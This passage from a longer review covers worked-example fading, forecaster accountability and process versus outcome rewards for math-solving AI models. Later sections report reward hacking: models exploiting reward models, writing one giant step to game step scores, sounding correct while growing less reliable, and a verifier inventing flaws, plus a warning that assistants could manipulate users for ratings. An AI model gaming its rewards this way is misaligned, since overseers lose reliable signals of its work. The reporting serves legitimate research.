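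Fading combined with prompts can also do worse than ordinary practice. In *Testing the ecological validity of faded worked examples in algebra*, 135 undergraduates did four weekly homework assignments for a college course. Those who solved problems in the usual way outperformed those who had faded examples with prompts. Most undergraduates have studied algebra before, so many of these students may have known too much to need the worked steps. Because the assignments were homework, nobody could see how carefully the students read the examples.

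### How quickly to remove the steps

If beginners need more guidance than advanced students, they should also need it for longer. Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein (2007), in *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning*, tested this with 235 first-year engineering students who were learning to analyze electrical circuits. A test a week earlier had sorted them into three levels of prior knowledge. All the students read the same introduction and then had to supply 12 steps. One worked step was removed after every two problems in the slow-fading group and after every problem in the fast-fading group, while a third group solved whole problems from the start.

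The table shows average scores, out of 19, on a test straight after practice. The test problems had the same structure as the practice problems.

| Prior knowledge | Slow fading | Fast fading | Whole problems from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| High | 16.9 | 18.9 | 18.6 |

The students in the middle did about equally well on all three schedules. On problems with a new structure, the effect of the schedule did not depend reliably on prior knowledge.

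Slow fading raised beginners' scores by more than three points, enough to bring them level with the advanced students on the same schedule. But students saw 12 worked steps with slow fading, 6 with fast fading and none in the third group, so we can't tell whether the beginners benefited from the gradual change or just from seeing more worked steps. Repeating the experiment with the same number of worked steps in each schedule would separate the two explanations.

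The results also cast some doubt on the idea that fading works by preventing errors. Students' scores on the practice steps did not differ reliably between the three schedules, although their test scores did. But the practice scores showed a similar, weaker pattern, so errors may still have played some part.

Most of the beginners who went straight to whole problems did not notice that they needed more help. Only 42% of them said that the pace was too fast, although their group did much worse than the beginners with slow fading. Letting students choose when to give up the worked steps would therefore be risky.

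Fading can also be too slow for advanced students, even when each new problem has one fewer worked step. In the 2006 experiment on electrical circuits by Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues, students with more prior knowledge did worse with fading than when they tried each problem before seeing an example.

### Letting a program decide

A fixed schedule removes a step whether or not the student is ready. Reisslein and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the program removed another step only if the student had just supplied the missing steps correctly, and otherwise kept the same number of worked steps. Students on this schedule did better on both near and far transfer than students given ordinary backward fading, without needing more time or more problems.

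Cognitive Tutors, the programs that grew out of the work of Anderson's group, allow a finer judgment. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) describes two ways they adapt to the student. Their hints follow her own route through a problem, and they track what she has learned from one problem to the next. The tracking method, called knowledge tracing, keeps a separate estimate of how well she knows each principle and updates it whenever she tries to use that principle.

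Suppose the program thinks there is a probability p that she knows a principle. If she knows it, she may still slip, with probability s. If she doesn't, she may guess correctly, with probability g. After a correct response, the new estimate is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)g}$$

With p = 0.4, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, one correct response raises the estimate to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.93. If her first response is wrong, the estimate falls to about 0.08. The program then adds a little for the chance that she learned something from the attempt.

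This creates a problem for fading, because a step the program has filled in is no evidence of what the student could have done herself. Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving*, describe how Salden and colleagues dealt with this in a geometry course. Suppose one of two complementary angles is 60 degrees. The program shows that the other is 30, and the student has to name the principle behind the step, "complementary angles". The program uses her explanations to determine when to stop filling in the steps for each principle, so she may have to calculate complementary angles herself while it still fills in the steps for a principle she finds harder.

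Salden and colleagues randomly assigned 57 German pupils to this adaptive fading, to fading on a fixed schedule, or to the standard program with no worked steps. All three groups had to explain every step. Adaptive fading did best, with fixed fading second. The adaptive group was ahead of the other two groups combined by 0.49 standard deviations right after the session and by 0.59 a week later.

The evidence that an adaptive schedule works better than a fixed one is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The comparison group included pupils who had no worked steps at all, so part of the advantage may have come from having worked steps. The first difference is also statistically significant only if the researchers ignore the possibility that adaptive fading does harm.

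In *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues report a larger effect from a classroom study. Students with adaptive fading scored 0.96 standard deviations higher on a delayed test than students who used the standard program, but the comparison involved only 22 students. In two Pennsylvania laboratory studies from the same project, with 45 and 62 students, fading on a fixed schedule improved neither test scores nor learning time.

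### Explanations as a measure of learning

Otieno and colleagues went back to the data from the 57 pupils to see whether explanations are a good basis for fading. Pupils who gave more wrong explanations did worse on near-transfer problems immediately afterward, with a correlation of −0.65. For wrong numerical answers, the correlation was only −0.34. On far-transfer problems a week later, the correlations were −0.49 for wrong explanations and −0.12 for wrong numerical answers.

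Some of this gap may come from the design. Pupils with worked steps had fewer numbers to enter, so the share they got wrong was a less precise measure. Still, we would expect a large gap if pupils can often find the right number without knowing the principle.

Each answer here was the result of a single step, so checking every step can still miss a misunderstanding, as it would with Cara's "4 + 5 = 9".

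### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven named the general problem the assistance dilemma. A tutor can give a student information or make her produce it herself. Giving it saves her a long and perhaps fruitless search, but she loses the practice.

Giving information helps partly by saving time. In *Comparing Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving*, Weitz, Salden and colleagues (2010) had college students learn to calculate statistics in pairs of similar problems. For the first problem of each pair, some students had step-by-step tutoring and others read a worked example. The example group took 18 minutes on average and the tutored group took 26. The example group scored 55% on the test and the tutored group 63%, but the difference was not reliable. In three studies, McLaren and colleagues also found about equal learning, in 21% less time with examples.

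*Accounting for Beneficial Effects of Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (Salden, Koedinger and colleagues, 2010) suggests that worked examples may help partly because they give beginners the information they need sooner, a benefit that doesn't depend on the limits of working memory.

In 2008, Koedinger, Aleven and two colleagues proposed scoring any kind of practice by how much a student can expect to learn for the time it takes:

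$$\text{score} = \frac{P\,B_{\text{success}} + (1-P)\,B_{\text{failure}}}{P\,C_{\text{success}} + (1-P)\,C_{\text{failure}}}$$

P is the probability that she gets the step right, B is how much she learns from a success or a failure, and C is the time each takes.

Comparing how much a student learns per minute could settle when to remove a worked step. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she gains three units of learning in one minute by solving a step correctly, one unit in two minutes by getting it wrong and seeing the correction, and one unit in one minute by reading the worked step. She should start solving the step herself once her chance of getting it right is better than one in three. If she learns nothing from a corrected mistake, she should wait until her chance is better than one in two.

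Knowledge tracing estimates P, and the program can record how long each step takes, but the benefits are still unknown. How much a student learns from a mistake depends on the task, since an error may be easier to see in a spreadsheet than in a probability problem. The benefits also depend on the test, because the best schedule for near transfer may not be the best for far transfer.

Even P is hard to measure in a person, because each attempt changes what she knows. A developer can measure P in a model by running it on the same step hundreds of times, without training it in between, and counting how often it succeeds.

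## Judges and forecasters held to account for process or for outcome

In the equations, photo problems and circuits, a wrong answer always meant a mistake in the work, and the teacher knew a method that would have avoided it. But a forecaster who gives a candidate a 75% chance of winning may have reasoned perfectly even if the candidate loses, so luck can make feedback on the answer misleading. Feedback on her method can also be misleading, because experts don't agree on a correct method and the evaluator may not know one.

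### Learning from unreliable cues

Psychologists study the effect of luck with tasks in which people predict an outcome from cues that are only sometimes right. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Castellan (1972) had 972 students make 300 predictions each. A screen showed a square or a triangle built from vertical or horizontal bars, and the student predicted whether a left or a right arrow would come next. Then the arrow appeared. In one version of the task, one feature (shape or bar direction) was useless, and the other indicated the correct arrow about 82% of the time.

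Students who received only this answer feedback were right on 61% of the first 100 predictions, 71% of the next 100 and 74% of the last 100. They could have reached 82% by always following the useful feature, but even at the end they went against it about 12% of the time.

No single arrow could prove a student's rule wrong, as a single new equation can with Cara's, because following the useful feature still gave the wrong answer nearly one time in five and following the useless one gave the right answer half the time. To tell the two rules apart, the student had to keep a rough count over many trials, which is hard to do from memory.

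Unreliable feedback also affects what people pay attention to. *Better Learning With More Error* (2009) describes two experiments in which people sorted things into categories. Those with fully reliable feedback concentrated on the relevant features, while those with unreliable feedback also learned how the irrelevant features were correlated. That knowledge might be useful if the task changed later, but it didn't help with the current task.

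### Telling people about the cues

Learners may do better if they also get "cognitive feedback", which is information about the cues and how the learner is using them. Every 10 or 20 trials, Castellan showed some students how strongly each feature had predicted the arrow, on a scale from 0 to 1. Others saw how strongly they had relied on each feature, both sets of numbers, or their percentage of correct predictions. With both sets of numbers, a student could compare her own method with a better one, much as a child can with strategy feedback.

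None of these messages improved accuracy overall. Castellan concluded that the numbers about the features made students' choices somewhat worse, mostly early in the experiment.

Some of the messages were unreliable because a useless feature can look useful by chance over only 10 or 20 trials. By the 200th trial, a number based on the last 10 trials varied about 4.5 times as much as one based on all the trials so far. Because the long-run numbers were steadier, they soon added little new information.

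The numbers also didn't include the direction of each cue. A student who reads that shape has a weight of 0.6 still doesn't know whether a square goes with the left arrow or the right one. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) reports three experiments with similar either-or cues, in which extra feedback did help when people could use it to infer each cue's direction.

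This may explain why cognitive feedback had usually worked in earlier studies, where the cues were quantities. Someone told that a quantity matters can guess that more of it means more of the outcome. People seem to find the opposite pattern hard to learn. In Schmitt and Dudycha's *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning* (1975), students given cues that were negatively related to the outcome did not learn the task.

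The form of the feedback matters too. Castellan cites a study by Hammond in which the relation between cue and outcome was a curve. Giving people a correlation coefficient did not help them, but a graph or a description in words did.

### Having to explain a judgment

Outside the laboratory, an evaluator seldom knows how much weight each cue deserves, but she can still decide what to hold people responsible for. Under outcome accountability, people expect someone to judge their results, while under process accountability they expect to explain how they reached their decisions, and the results don't count. The explanation usually covers the whole method, so process accountability is closer to strategy feedback than to step feedback. It can also change how people work before they receive any feedback.

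In most laboratory experiments, process accountability has worked better than outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who had to explain their process were less inclined to keep investing in failing projects, gave more realistic probabilities and paid closer attention. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking study in which a focus on process also led to better decisions.

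But the advantage seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies that measured how well people predicted an outcome from several cues. Patil and colleagues report that participants held accountable for process expected an interview about their method, while those held accountable for outcome earned bonuses for accuracy.

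In some of the tasks, each cue raised or lowered the outcome by a fixed amount. House prices would work like this if an extra bedroom added the same amount everywhere. In other tasks, the effect of one cue depended on another. For example, a swimming pool might raise the price of a house by $20,000 in a hot town and lower it by $20,000 in a cold one. Someone looking for a single rule about pools would find that, on average, they make no difference.

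Process accountability led to better predictions than outcome accountability when the cues added up, but not when they interacted. De Langhe and colleagues think that people who have to explain themselves look harder for a rule about each cue. Such rules work well for the number of bedrooms, which affects a house's price independently of its other features, but not for a pool, whose effect depends on those features. To price a house with a pool, it is better to remember what similar houses sold for, and having to explain their process did not make people better at this. In two of the studies, the effect of accountability also depended on how analytical the participants were.

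Patil and colleagues write that the studies by de Langhe and colleagues showed outcome accountability improved performance when cues interacted. In their own summary, de Langhe and colleagues claim only that the advantage of process accountability did not extend to those tasks.

Even the advantage on additive tasks is uncertain. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) followed up the research with an additive task and one in which the cues multiplied, and found that having to justify the judgment process affected neither accuracy nor strategy use. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, notes that independent researchers have repeated hardly any of the experiments in this field. It is also unclear why the two kinds of accountability would have different effects. Some researchers believe outcome accountability does harm by causing stress, but Sluga knew of only one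 study that had measured stress, and it found similar levels under both kinds.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Laboratory experiments usually last a single session, which leaves people little time to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a much longer test, which was part of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They could change a forecast until the question closed.

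All of them first took a 90-minute online course. It taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before, to update their forecasts as news came in, and to review their past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- **Outcome accountability:** only accuracy would count, however they achieved it.
- **Process accountability:** only the quality of their forecasting process would count, so bad luck on a question could not hurt their score.
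- **Hybrid accountability:** accuracy and process would count equally.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it was based on four habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament: updating forecasts often, putting links in written explanations, clicking on news stories and writing comments. Participants knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted. For the other half, an average of about 11 trained forecasters rated each explanation on how useful it was and how well it applied what the course taught.

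The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, her score is

$$(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

If it doesn't happen, her score is 1.125. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

The Brier score shows why holding forecasters accountable for outcomes requires many outcomes. Suppose an event has a 75% chance of happening, and a careful forecaster says 75% while an overconfident one says 100%. Three times out of four, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score (0 against 0.125). But when the event fails to happen, her score is 2, so her long-run average is 0.5, against 0.375 for the careful forecaster. Over 100 separate questions like this, the careful forecaster would almost certainly come out ahead.

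For the main comparison, the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average. They also checked how often readers changed their own forecasts after reading a participant's explanation.

| Accountability | Scores during the tournament | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy, as questions closed | 0.277 | 8.2% |
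| Hybrid | Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | Process, monthly | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The difference between outcome and process accountability was statistically reliable but small (d = 0.23). For scale, a forecaster who always assigned a probability of 63% to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.277, and one who always assigned 59% would score about 0.33.

Among individual forecasters, the advantage of outcome accountability was smaller still, and it was not reliable on a second measure of accuracy. Forecasters with process accountability and those with outcome accountability did about equally well on the early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Individuals with hybrid accountability did about as well as the outcome group throughout.

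The tournament also had a group with no accountability, whose average forecast scored much worse, at 0.411. But the researchers recruited these people separately, with fewer entry requirements, and gave them neither training nor feedback. The gap therefore can't show how much accountability itself improves forecasts.

### What the process score missed

Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged on their process stick to accepted practice, while people judged on their results have more reason to experiment. The researchers did not observe this directly, but it would explain why the gap took time to appear.

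In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, so the course doesn't seem to have taught bad habits. But rewarding people for using the guidelines won't necessarily make them more accurate. Someone who follows the news closely may click on more stories and also forecast better, even if the clicking itself does little to improve the forecasts. The course may not have mattered much, since forecasters with outcome accountability and no training did as well as those who had taken it.

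The ratings also didn't reflect how confident forecasters were, because the raters read each explanation with the probability removed. Suppose two people write the same thoughtful case that North Korea won't test a missile, but one puts the chance of a test at 30% and the other at 3%. They would get the same rating, but if there is no test, their Brier scores would be 0.18 and 0.002. Forecasters could learn how confident to be only from the accuracy score.

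People under process accountability also wrote explanations that persuaded readers more easily, but each change of mind improved the readers' forecasts no more than usual. About 85% of the changes were improvements, so the extra persuasion still helped readers. But an explanation's persuasiveness can be a poor guide to the writer's own accuracy, which is also a concern when training process reward models on people's judgments.

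Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of the process score, and that more specific feedback on each guideline could have helped. Accuracy scores also arrived about three times a month, but process scores only once. The dropout rate was higher with process accountability (20%) than with outcome accountability (15%), which may have affected the comparison.

The experiment also did not test what happens without answer feedback. Participants held accountable for process still learned the outcome of each question, although they did not see their accuracy scores until the end. They therefore had much of the same information as the other participants, but less reason to use it.

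### Effort and conformity

Accountability may change how hard people try, or how closely they follow instructions, without teaching them anything. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on the tournament, told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. People often cope by adopting the view they think the evaluator holds. Tetlock thinks accountability helps when people know in advance that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said.

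Process accountability may have done so well in the laboratory because, in most of the experiments that Patil and colleagues reviewed, participants did not know what the evaluator considered a good method. They couldn't just conform, so they had to think of reasons that would satisfy anyone. They may also have felt more respected, because an interview, unlike a bonus for accuracy, suggests that the researcher cares what they think. Neither benefit is likely when a manager marks people on whether they followed a checklist.

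In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) studied people who had a rule to follow in a task with unreliable cues. Process accountability led people to stick to the rule too closely, and outcome accountability led them to depart from it too often.

An experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) shows how departing from a rule can make judgments less accurate. Participants saw a student's grades in three courses and guessed whether the student had graduated with honors. The researchers told them that they would be right 70% of the time if they guessed "honors" for students with at least two A's and "not honors" for the rest. People whose rewards depended on accuracy broke this rule more often than others and did worse. People are tempted to look for a better rule when the one they have fails in three cases out of ten, but someone who goes against such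 a rule at random in a fifth of cases will be right only 62% of the time.

In two further studies, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that group norms focused on oneself reduced the excessive conformity under process accountability, while norms focused on others reduced the excessive rule-breaking under outcome accountability.

In the forecasting tournament, the advantage of outcome accountability grew over time. This is one reply to the objection that outcome accountability only made people try harder, because we might expect extra effort to help from the first month, whereas learning takes time. But people with process accountability could also have lost interest over the months, and more of them did drop out. A retention test in which everyone made forecasts without being judged would help settle this, but the tournament did not include one.

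### When the evaluator prefers a worse method

Process accountability keeps people from abandoning the rule, which helps when the rule is the best available and the remaining errors are bad luck, but it can also stop them from using a better method when there is one. Sluga concludes from the experiments that outcome accountability leads to better performance when the evaluator's standard doesn't suit the task.

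An evaluator may take a long time to discover that her standard is the problem. Suppose she insists on a rule that is right 70% of the time, and an employee has found one that is right 80% of the time. If each applies their own rule to 20 separate cases, the evaluator's rule will do at least as well about three times in ten. With 200 cases each, that falls to about one time in a hundred. Until enough cases accumulate, the employee has little evidence that the new rule is better, and under pure process accountability the evaluator marks the employee down for using it.

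School mathematics mostly avoids these difficulties. The answer key doesn't depend on luck, and a teacher can use logic to check whether a step is valid, even if she would have taken a different one. But she can still reject a good step because it isn't the one she expected, as the LISP Tutor did when a student tried to count up instead of down.

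## Mathematics models rewarded for steps or for final answers

AI researchers also made their first close comparisons of process and outcome supervision in school mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### Word problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They gave one version five solved examples, then trained it only on its own attempts that reached the right answer. They trained another to reproduce full solutions written by people.

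The researchers measured how often each model gave a wrong final answer. They also had people read 200 solutions per model that reached the right answer, to see how many contained a faulty step. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. One model correctly calculated that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get 12, the correct answer.

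For each test problem, a model generated 96 solutions. The researchers took the most common answer or used a reward model to weight the solutions. In some versions, they also used a reward model to select which of the model's own attempts it would train on.

| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempts with right answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
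| Human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own attempts with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own attempts chosen by outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then own attempts chosen by outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
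| Human solutions, then own attempts chosen by process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, but the one trained on answers alone reached right answers through faulty reasoning more often. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters who checked the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if only mistakes that both raters saw were counted, and rise to 31.7% if mistakes that either rater saw were counted.

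This comparison also doesn't show how much it helps to judge each step of a model's work, because a model that copies human solutions is learning from something like worked examples. The last two rows are a better test, since both models started from the same human solutions and then learned from attempts that a reward model had chosen. The two models did about equally well. However, the process reward model had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and it began as a copy of the outcome reward model, so it had already learned a good deal from final answers.

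The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Training on answers can work in mathematics because bad steps seldom lead to right answers, just as the children's answers and methods nearly always agreed. The researchers warn that it may fail elsewhere. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might get high ratings by manipulating people.

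### Choosing the best of many solutions

Step labels had a clearer advantage in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). It used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more labels. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution.

The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A single doubtful step could therefore lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.2, the score drops to 0.17.

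To test the reward models, the researchers had a separate model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. Each reward model picked one, and a program checked its answer. The process reward model's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than both the outcome reward model and taking the most common answer, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

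The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models. This time, every reward model trained on the same solutions, and the large process reward model supplied labels in place of people. The researchers compared three kinds of label:

- whether each step was correct, up to the first mistake
- whether the solution as a whole was free of mistakes
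- whether the final answer was right

Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Judging the whole solution worked better than checking only the answer, because an answer check also accepts solutions like Cara's. This resembles the difference between strategy feedback and answer feedback. Step labels brought a further gain because they also showed where the mistake was.

But the model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained on these scores. Using the scores to pick the best of 1,860 solutions doesn't show that they can teach a model to write better ones. Training is also a harder test of a reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad solution, a model trained on its scores will write that kind more and more often, while a fixed model will write it only as often as before.

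### Step scores without human labels

Researchers can also estimate step scores from final answers alone. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model continues from a given step many times and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer.

Suppose a model writes Ben's solution to 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, and we run 100 continuations from each point. With invented numbers, the results might be:

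| Last step written | Continuations that reach 9 | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | |
| "The two sides must be equal" | 80 | +0.30 |
| "3 + 4 + 5 = 11" | 10 | −0.70 |
| "11 − 3 = 8" | 0 | −0.10 |

The big drop shows where Ben went wrong. The success rate doesn't fall straight to zero because a few continuations correct his mistake.

A developer could reward each step with the success rate itself or with the change in it. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change, known as the advantage, leads to the same best behavior as rewarding the outcome, while rewarding the success rate can lead to worse behavior. The sum of the changes suggests why. If V_t is the success rate after step t, then

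$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_T - V_{T-1}) = V_T - V_0$$

Ben's changes add up to −0.5, and the changes in any solution that ends in 9 add up to +0.5. Extra steps can't raise the total. But if the reward for each step were its success rate, a model could keep writing "The two sides must be equal" and get about 0.8 each time.

These estimates take a lot of computing. With 100 continuations per step, a success rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and scoring a ten-step solution takes about a thousand continuations. With only eight per step, the typical error can be 18 points. The scores also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A weak model may fail after a good step, and a strong one may repair a bad step so often that the mistake barely lowers the score.

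Since the scores come from answers, they also have the weakness of answer feedback. If the model writes Cara's rule, "Add the two numbers before the equal sign", nearly every continuation will reach 9, so the step will get a high score.

A teacher couldn't produce such scores for a child. She would have to return Ben a hundred times to the moment before he added the numbers, each time with no memory of his earlier attempts. She could give his half-finished solution to a hundred other children, but their work wouldn't show what Ben would do.

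### The turn to final answers in 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get with answer checks alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no training on human solutions in between. It was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The researchers left the reasoning itself unconstrained because they thought human patterns might keep the model from finding better ones.

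For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions and learned from them using the *DeepSeekMath* method. Its accuracy on AIME, an American high-school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly reviewed its work and tried other approaches, although training did not directly reward these changes.

The researchers decided not to use reward models for reasoning tasks, whether trained on outcomes or on steps. They had found that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and that retraining the reward model takes a lot of computing. They also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were not always good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. They still thought reward models trained on steps were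 good for choosing among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had found.

R1-Zero shows that a capable model can improve greatly without step rewards. The team did not publish a matched run with step rewards, so we can't conclude that they would have worked worse. The results also depended on the starting model. The same method had failed with two smaller general-purpose models, although it later worked on a small model built for mathematics.

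Answer rewards also left the reasoning hard to read. R1-Zero often mixed languages within a solution, so for the final R1 model, the researchers added a reward for using one language. This made the solutions easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### How a model exploits step scores

*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when a process reward model scored the steps, the usual method of crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones made training collapse almost at once.

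Adding up step scores can rank a flawed solution above a sound one just because it is longer. A solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 totals 2.8, while a sound two-step solution with 0.9 for each step totals only 1.8. *Stop Summation* recommends using the lowest step score instead, which is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.9 for the second.

Models can exploit step scores in other ways. In one version of the training, recorded in *Logs of PURE*, the calculation happened to favor solutions with fewer steps. The model learned to write fewer, much longer steps, until each solution was a single huge step. An answer check doesn't reward this, because the way a solution is divided doesn't affect its score.

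Adding some answer checks to the step rewards helped. Cheng, Li and colleagues, who ran these experiments, report an average accuracy on five mathematics tests of 49.3% with step rewards alone, 48.3% with answer rewards alone and 53.3% with both. The combined version checked answers on only a tenth of the problems, which was enough to keep training stable. The size of the gain is less certain, because a gap of a few points may be due to chance. A version that checked answers on all the problems averaged 50.9%, and most of the difference between it and the combined version came from a single test.

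Some ways of exploiting a reward model are harder to spot than a one-step solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a reward model gives higher scores to steps that look plausible, the model it trains may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Uesato and colleagues point out that a written solution need not match the computation that produced the answer. Rewarding visible reasoning may therefore change the written steps more than the underlying computation.

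### Grading proofs

Checking final answers doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof, because the reasoning is the whole answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. So less than a year after R1, DeepSeek was again using a trained model to judge reasoning during training.

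The judge, called a verifier, reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The researchers trained the verifier to match mathematicians' scores, then used its scores as rewards for a model that writes proofs. Each proof gets one score, so this is closer to judging a whole method than to process supervision, even though the verifier has to examine the steps to assign that score.

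At first, the verifier could earn full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if it invented a flaw and missed the real one, much as Cara reached 9 with a bad rule. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. That model's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

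Training also rewarded the proof-writing model for judging its own proofs accurately, so reporting an error earned more than calling a flawed proof correct. With extensive search and checking, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

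In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to train one of the three models in a system that officially entered the 2026 IMO. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments by its verifiers gave the proof full marks. Even so, it estimated its score at about 32. The overestimate came entirely from two problems on which official graders gave only one point each. A separate panel of models also overrated those two proofs.

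*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also requires unanimous approval, from eight checks. If each check had a 70% chance of missing a flaw, independently of the others, all eight would miss it only about 6% of the time. But if the verifier can't recognize a certain kind of flaw at all, eight checks are no better than one. The errors Moshkov and colleagues found seem to be of this kind.

### Letting software check the steps

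A formal proof avoids much of this problem. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks whether each step follows from the rules, however plausible it looks. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used Lean to reward both complete proofs and individual steps. The first error in a failed proof counts against every later step, as in the labels that Uesato and colleagues collected.

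After this training, one model solved 59.2% of the competition problems in MiniF2F within 64 attempts, up from 56.7%. Its score on ProofNet, another set of problems, hardly changed (19.1% before and 19.0% after). These figures don't separate the effect of step rewards from that of further training, but Kim and Yun report that adding step rewards worked better than using outcome rewards alone in most settings. Lean may accept a step that doesn't help complete the proof, so even perfect checking can't show which valid steps are useful.

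Most mathematical writing is not in Lean, so researchers are trying to bring Lean's reliability to ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs written proofs with Lean versions, uses a model to check that the two match, and trains a verifier on the resulting step labels to read ordinary proofs. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applies formal checks to logic problems that require the model to give structured proof steps along with its answer.

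Simpler automatic checks can penalize good work. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* bases the step reward on how well the model's calculations match a reference solution, so a model that takes a different but valid route could lose reward.

Researchers have therefore returned to step rewards, but usually combine them with a more reliable check. *VeriGate* (2026) takes the usefulness of step rewards as given and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of answer checks. One method for training models to write code rewards good reasoning only if the finished program works.

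### How much a final answer can reveal

Two theoretical results seem to disagree about whether outcome supervision must fall behind step-by-step supervision as solutions get longer. The proof by Jia and colleagues implies that it need not fall far behind if the recorded attempts have good coverage. Emadi (2026) proves in *The Critical Horizon* that the data needed to judge an early step from final outcomes can grow exponentially with the step's distance from the end.

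Jia and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how often a good solver would reach a situation and make a particular choice there with how often this happens in the recorded attempts. Let C be the largest such ratio, H the number of steps and n the number of attempts. Leaving out some smaller factors, the error from learning step rewards out of totals is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

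If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires at most about eight times as many attempts.

Whether C stays the same depends on what counts as "the same situation". The problem in Zhang and colleagues' calculation has five steps, with ten options at each. Assume that options are chosen at random in the recorded attempts. If situations differ only in how many steps are done, a good choice appears at each step in a tenth of the attempts, and C is 10. If every different history is a new situation, the complete right solution appears once in 100,000 attempts, and C is 100,000.

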